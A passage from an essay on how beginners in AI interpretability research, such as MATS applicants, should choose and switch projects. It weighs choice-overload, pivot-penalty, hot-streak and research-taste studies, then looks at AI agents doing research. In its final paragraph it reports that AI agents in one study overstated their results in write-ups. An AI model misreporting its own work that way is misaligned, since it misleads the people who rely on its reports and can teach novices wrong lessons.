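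The contradiction is real, but its effects are limited. Applicants can take a problem from his long list of suggestions, a shortcut of the kind he recommends to beginners. They can then show good judgment in which experiments they run and how sceptical they are of the results. The 20-hour limit, with up to two more hours for a summary, also restricts how much time a poor choice can waste. Nanda allows unlimited time for general learning beforehand, so applicants can do mini-projects first and avoid making the application their first attempt at research.

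Applicants who bring their own idea take a bigger risk. Nanda says he loves to be surprised, so an original problem might impress him more than one from his list. But newcomers can't easily tell what would surprise someone who runs a research team, and an unfamiliar problem may turn out to be impossible in 20 hours. Nanda also calls his assessments "super noisy", so even an excellent choice wouldn't guarantee a place. Most beginners would probably do better to spend an hour or two with his list and put the rest of their effort into the experiments and the write-up.

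## Where the two views part and what the evidence shows

Nanda, Alon and Fischbach all argue from their experience of supervising people. Researchers could settle much of the dispute by telling some beginners, picked at random, to start a project within a day, telling the rest to spend a month choosing, and testing both groups a year later. Nobody seems to have done this. Most of the relevant studies are about shoppers or established scientists, and some apply much better than others to a beginner with a three-day project.

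### Too many options

Nanda's 2022 advice assumed that a beginner facing 200 problems might be unable to pick one. Psychologists call this choice overload. In the best-known experiment, published in 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table of either six or 24 jams in a grocery store. More shoppers stopped at the larger display, but only 3% of them bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

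Later experiments were much less consistent. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) pooled the results of 50 experiments with 5,036 participants, who chose among things like chocolates, phones, charities and potential dates. The small sets averaged seven options and the large ones 34. Most of the experiments measured how satisfied people were with their choice, or whether they chose anything at all. The average effect of the larger set was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), which is practically nothing. Scheibehenne had also repeated the jam experiment with 504 shoppers in Germany and found no overload.

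The results behind this average vary widely. Some experiments found strong overload, while in others people did better with more options, especially if they had expertise or already knew what they liked. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, 2015) pooled 99 results from 7,202 participants and found a significant overall effect once they accounted for four conditions. Overload was more likely when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure of their preferences, or they wanted to choose with little effort. Scheibehenne and colleagues had looked for conditions that reliably produce overload and found none sufficient. The two teams disagree about how predictable overload is, but both found that it depends on who is choosing and how.

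A beginner choosing a research problem seems likely to struggle with too many options. They have little expertise, may not know what they enjoy, and can't easily compare a problem about refusal with one about arithmetic. Nanda sorted the problems in his catalogue by area, which may have helped. In an experiment with coffee, a larger selection made people less satisfied only when it wasn't sorted into categories.

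MATS applicants have two more reasons to feel overloaded. Two experiments found overload only when people had to choose quickly. In *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd found overload when people knew they would have to justify their choice. Nanda's applicants have 20 hours and must explain their project to him, so they may find it hardest to choose when the choice matters most.

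The evidence gives less support to Nanda's original diagnosis of perfectionism. Psychologists distinguish maximisers, who look for the best option, from satisficers, who take one that is good enough. Maximisers are often less happy with what they pick, but studies that tested whether large selections affected them more than other people did not find that they did. A perfectionist may therefore be as dissatisfied with a project picked from five as with one picked from 200. Nanda's reminder that they can switch projects might help them more than a shorter list would.

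None of these experiments is much like choosing a project, because the participants mostly made quick choices with few lasting consequences. Iyengar and Lepper came closest when they asked people to write essays. People with more topics to choose from wrote worse essays, but the 2010 average doesn't include this result. Scheibehenne and colleagues also point out that researchers can't tell from short experiments whether someone is procrastinating or sensibly waiting for a better option. That distinction matters for someone who has spent a month comparing research agendas.

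### The cost of a pivot

Nanda's advice to pivot by default after a sprint looks risky in light of *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025). The study used millions of papers and patents to measure how far each new piece of work departed from the same people's earlier work. Work that departed further had less impact.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version of the paper praised the data but thought the researchers had not sufficiently explored the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested other explanations for the pattern, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer.

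Even if the penalty is real, beginners should avoid most of it. Someone on their second mini-project has little of the knowledge and reputation that an established scientist leaves behind when changing subject. The researchers also measured distance by journals, not by finer differences in topic. A beginner who drops a project on refusal and starts one on lie detection would read much the same literature and use the same software, so by this measure they would hardly have moved.

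The penalty for pivoting is more relevant to experienced people who come to interpretability from elsewhere. Nanda's past scholars include professors and startup founders. For a physics professor, the penalty would come from moving into AI, and that decision deserves more care than the choice of a first project once there.

Research on hot streaks gives a more favourable picture of switching. A hot streak is a burst of high-impact work within a career. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, studied 20,040 scientists, along with artists and film directors, to find out what people were doing just before their streaks began. They grouped each scientist's papers into topics using the papers' citations, then calculated how widely the scientist had spread their work in a given period:

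H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) / log n

Here n is the number of papers and each p is the share of them on one topic. Someone who wrote eight papers would score 0 if all were on one topic, 1 if each was on a different topic, and one third if they were split evenly between two topics.

Scientists spread their work more widely before a streak, and less widely during it, than would be expected if the streak had started at a random point. Scientists who explored and then focused were 19.2% more likely to start a streak than in randomised careers. Those who explored without then focusing, or focused without having explored, were less likely than the baseline to start one.

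This sequence resembles Nanda's plan of several mini-projects followed by a longer one. It also resembles Alon's three months of looking around before committing, but the scientists in the study explored by publishing papers on different topics, which is closer to trying problems than to reading about them. Advocates of careful choice can point out that the topic scientists settled on was less likely to be the latest, most cited or most popular of those they had tried, which suggests that they had thought about where to focus.

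The data can't show that exploring caused the streaks. A scientist whose paper does very well has a reason to write more like it, so success may have led to focus rather than the other way round. Liu and colleagues also couldn't see what people with very early streaks had done beforehand, which is the period when a beginner would do mini-projects, so the study is weaker evidence about how to spend a month than about how to spend a decade.

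The two findings are compatible. Papers in an unfamiliar area may do badly on average and still lead a researcher to the subject of their best work. A beginner loses only days to a failed project, but benefits from switching areas only if they eventually settle on one.

### Learning to choose

Nanda's best evidence that newcomers can learn research by doing it comes from the people he has mentored. By August 2025 he had supervised more than 30 papers through MATS. Seven of his former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two were leading teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

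However, Nanda selects his scholars so strictly that many of them would probably have done well anyway. He also helps them choose their problems, so a pair could publish a good paper without learning how to find the next problem. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety, and reported that three-month fellowships were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

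People who narrowly missed a place would make a better comparison. Nanda's assessments are noisy, so luck must decide many of the places near the threshold, and applicants just above and below it should be about equally able. If those who got in had better ideas of their own two years later, the program would probably be the cause. But this comparison would not separate the effect of doing projects from the effect of Nanda's supervision. Some of the comparison group has also had his help, since he helped eight to ten people who had done only the online phase of one cohort write papers from their sprint projects.

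It is also hard to say who chooses well. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare pairs of AI safety proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the final 92 pairs relied on judgments they were strongly confident in. Even so, the estimated agreement among humans was only 77%, where guessing would give 50%. Beginners who do the exercise of comparing their own ratings of ideas with a mentor's may therefore partly be learning one person's preferences. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may all be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

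A 2016 paper in *Science* by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues raises a more basic doubt about learning from experience. They found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. They modelled a paper's impact as luck multiplied by Q, a number representing the scientist's ability to produce high-impact work. Q stayed about the same throughout a career. If scientists got much better at choosing problems with every project, one would expect Q to rise.

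This is weaker evidence against Nanda's view than it seems. Q combines everything that affects a paper's citations, so better judgment could be offset by, say, less time for hands-on work. The model also describes people with long publication records, whose starting Q already includes whatever they learned before their first papers. Nanda's beginners are still at that earlier stage. So the model gives some reason to doubt that taste keeps improving for decades, but very little reason to doubt that a novice can improve in a few months.

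*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) later found that performance can change temporarily, using a model in which each person has a normal level of impact and a different level during a streak. People didn't produce detectably more work during streaks. A temporary rise in impact is hard to explain as a learned skill, since people should keep the skill afterwards. It could mean that they had found a particularly good problem, which would support Hamming's and Alon's case for choosing later projects carefully.

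### Cheaper trials and cheaper skills

AI agents make it easier to try several problems, which favours Nanda's approach, but they may also reduce the value of the skills that beginners practise while trying them.

The best evidence about those skills is in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 eight open-ended AI research tasks, and measured how well each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them. They compared the models with the best attempt by human experts, recruiting 24 in total and at least two for each task. A researcher who reaches the same score with half as much computing for experiments counts as having twice the taste. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that.

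Models are therefore improving fast at choosing the next experiment, which Nanda counts as part of research taste. But Jaffe and Sherburn gave every participant a fixed problem, so their results don't show whether a model can choose a good one.

Models are still worse than experienced researchers at judging research ideas. On the 92 pairs of proposals in the test by Baig and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts 60% of the time, 17 percentage points below the estimate for humans. A beginner who asks a model to rank 20 project ideas will get advice better than chance but worse than an experienced mentor's. This gap could close quickly if models improve at judging proposals as fast as they have at designing experiments.

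AI agents also have trouble coming up with a new idea and making it work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the human method. They ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best result was 15% of the human method's improvement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies and draws a similar contrast between this kind of work and tasks where success is easy to verify.

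AI researchers had largely expected this. Those Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The employers and funders interviewed by MATS Research expect that within two to five years there will be less demand for junior people who mainly carry out experiments, and more for people with research taste. They called taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. MATS Research describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, and it told a reader who asked that it had not formally checked how well its 2024 predictions had held up.

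The same organisations still strongly prefer people who can quickly run experiments on an established agenda. Agents also haven't removed the need for people to carry out the work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. A beginner looking for a first job soon would still benefit from the skills that Nanda wants them to learn first. Someone starting a five-year PhD has more reason to worry that those skills will lose their value.

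If taste is becoming more valuable, beginners need to acquire it sooner. On Nanda's account, they do this by seeing the results of many different ideas, so its rising value is a poor reason to choose a first project more carefully. With agents, someone who used to finish two mini-projects in a fortnight might now be able to follow ten. That could shorten the slowest feedback loop in his table, at least for learning whether an idea is workable. Finding out whether other researchers cared about the result would still take months or years.

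But the beginner has to be able to trust what the agents report. In the tests by Owen and Bye, the agents overstated their results in their write-ups. The interviews by MATS Research suggest that this is especially dangerous for novices, because senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior ones often accept it uncritically. In Nanda's comparison with a neural network, a beginner who believes ten inflated reports is training on wrong answers and may learn to prefer bad ideas. To avoid this, beginners could run their first few projects largely by hand, then give agents more of the work and repeat the most important experiment in each project themselves.
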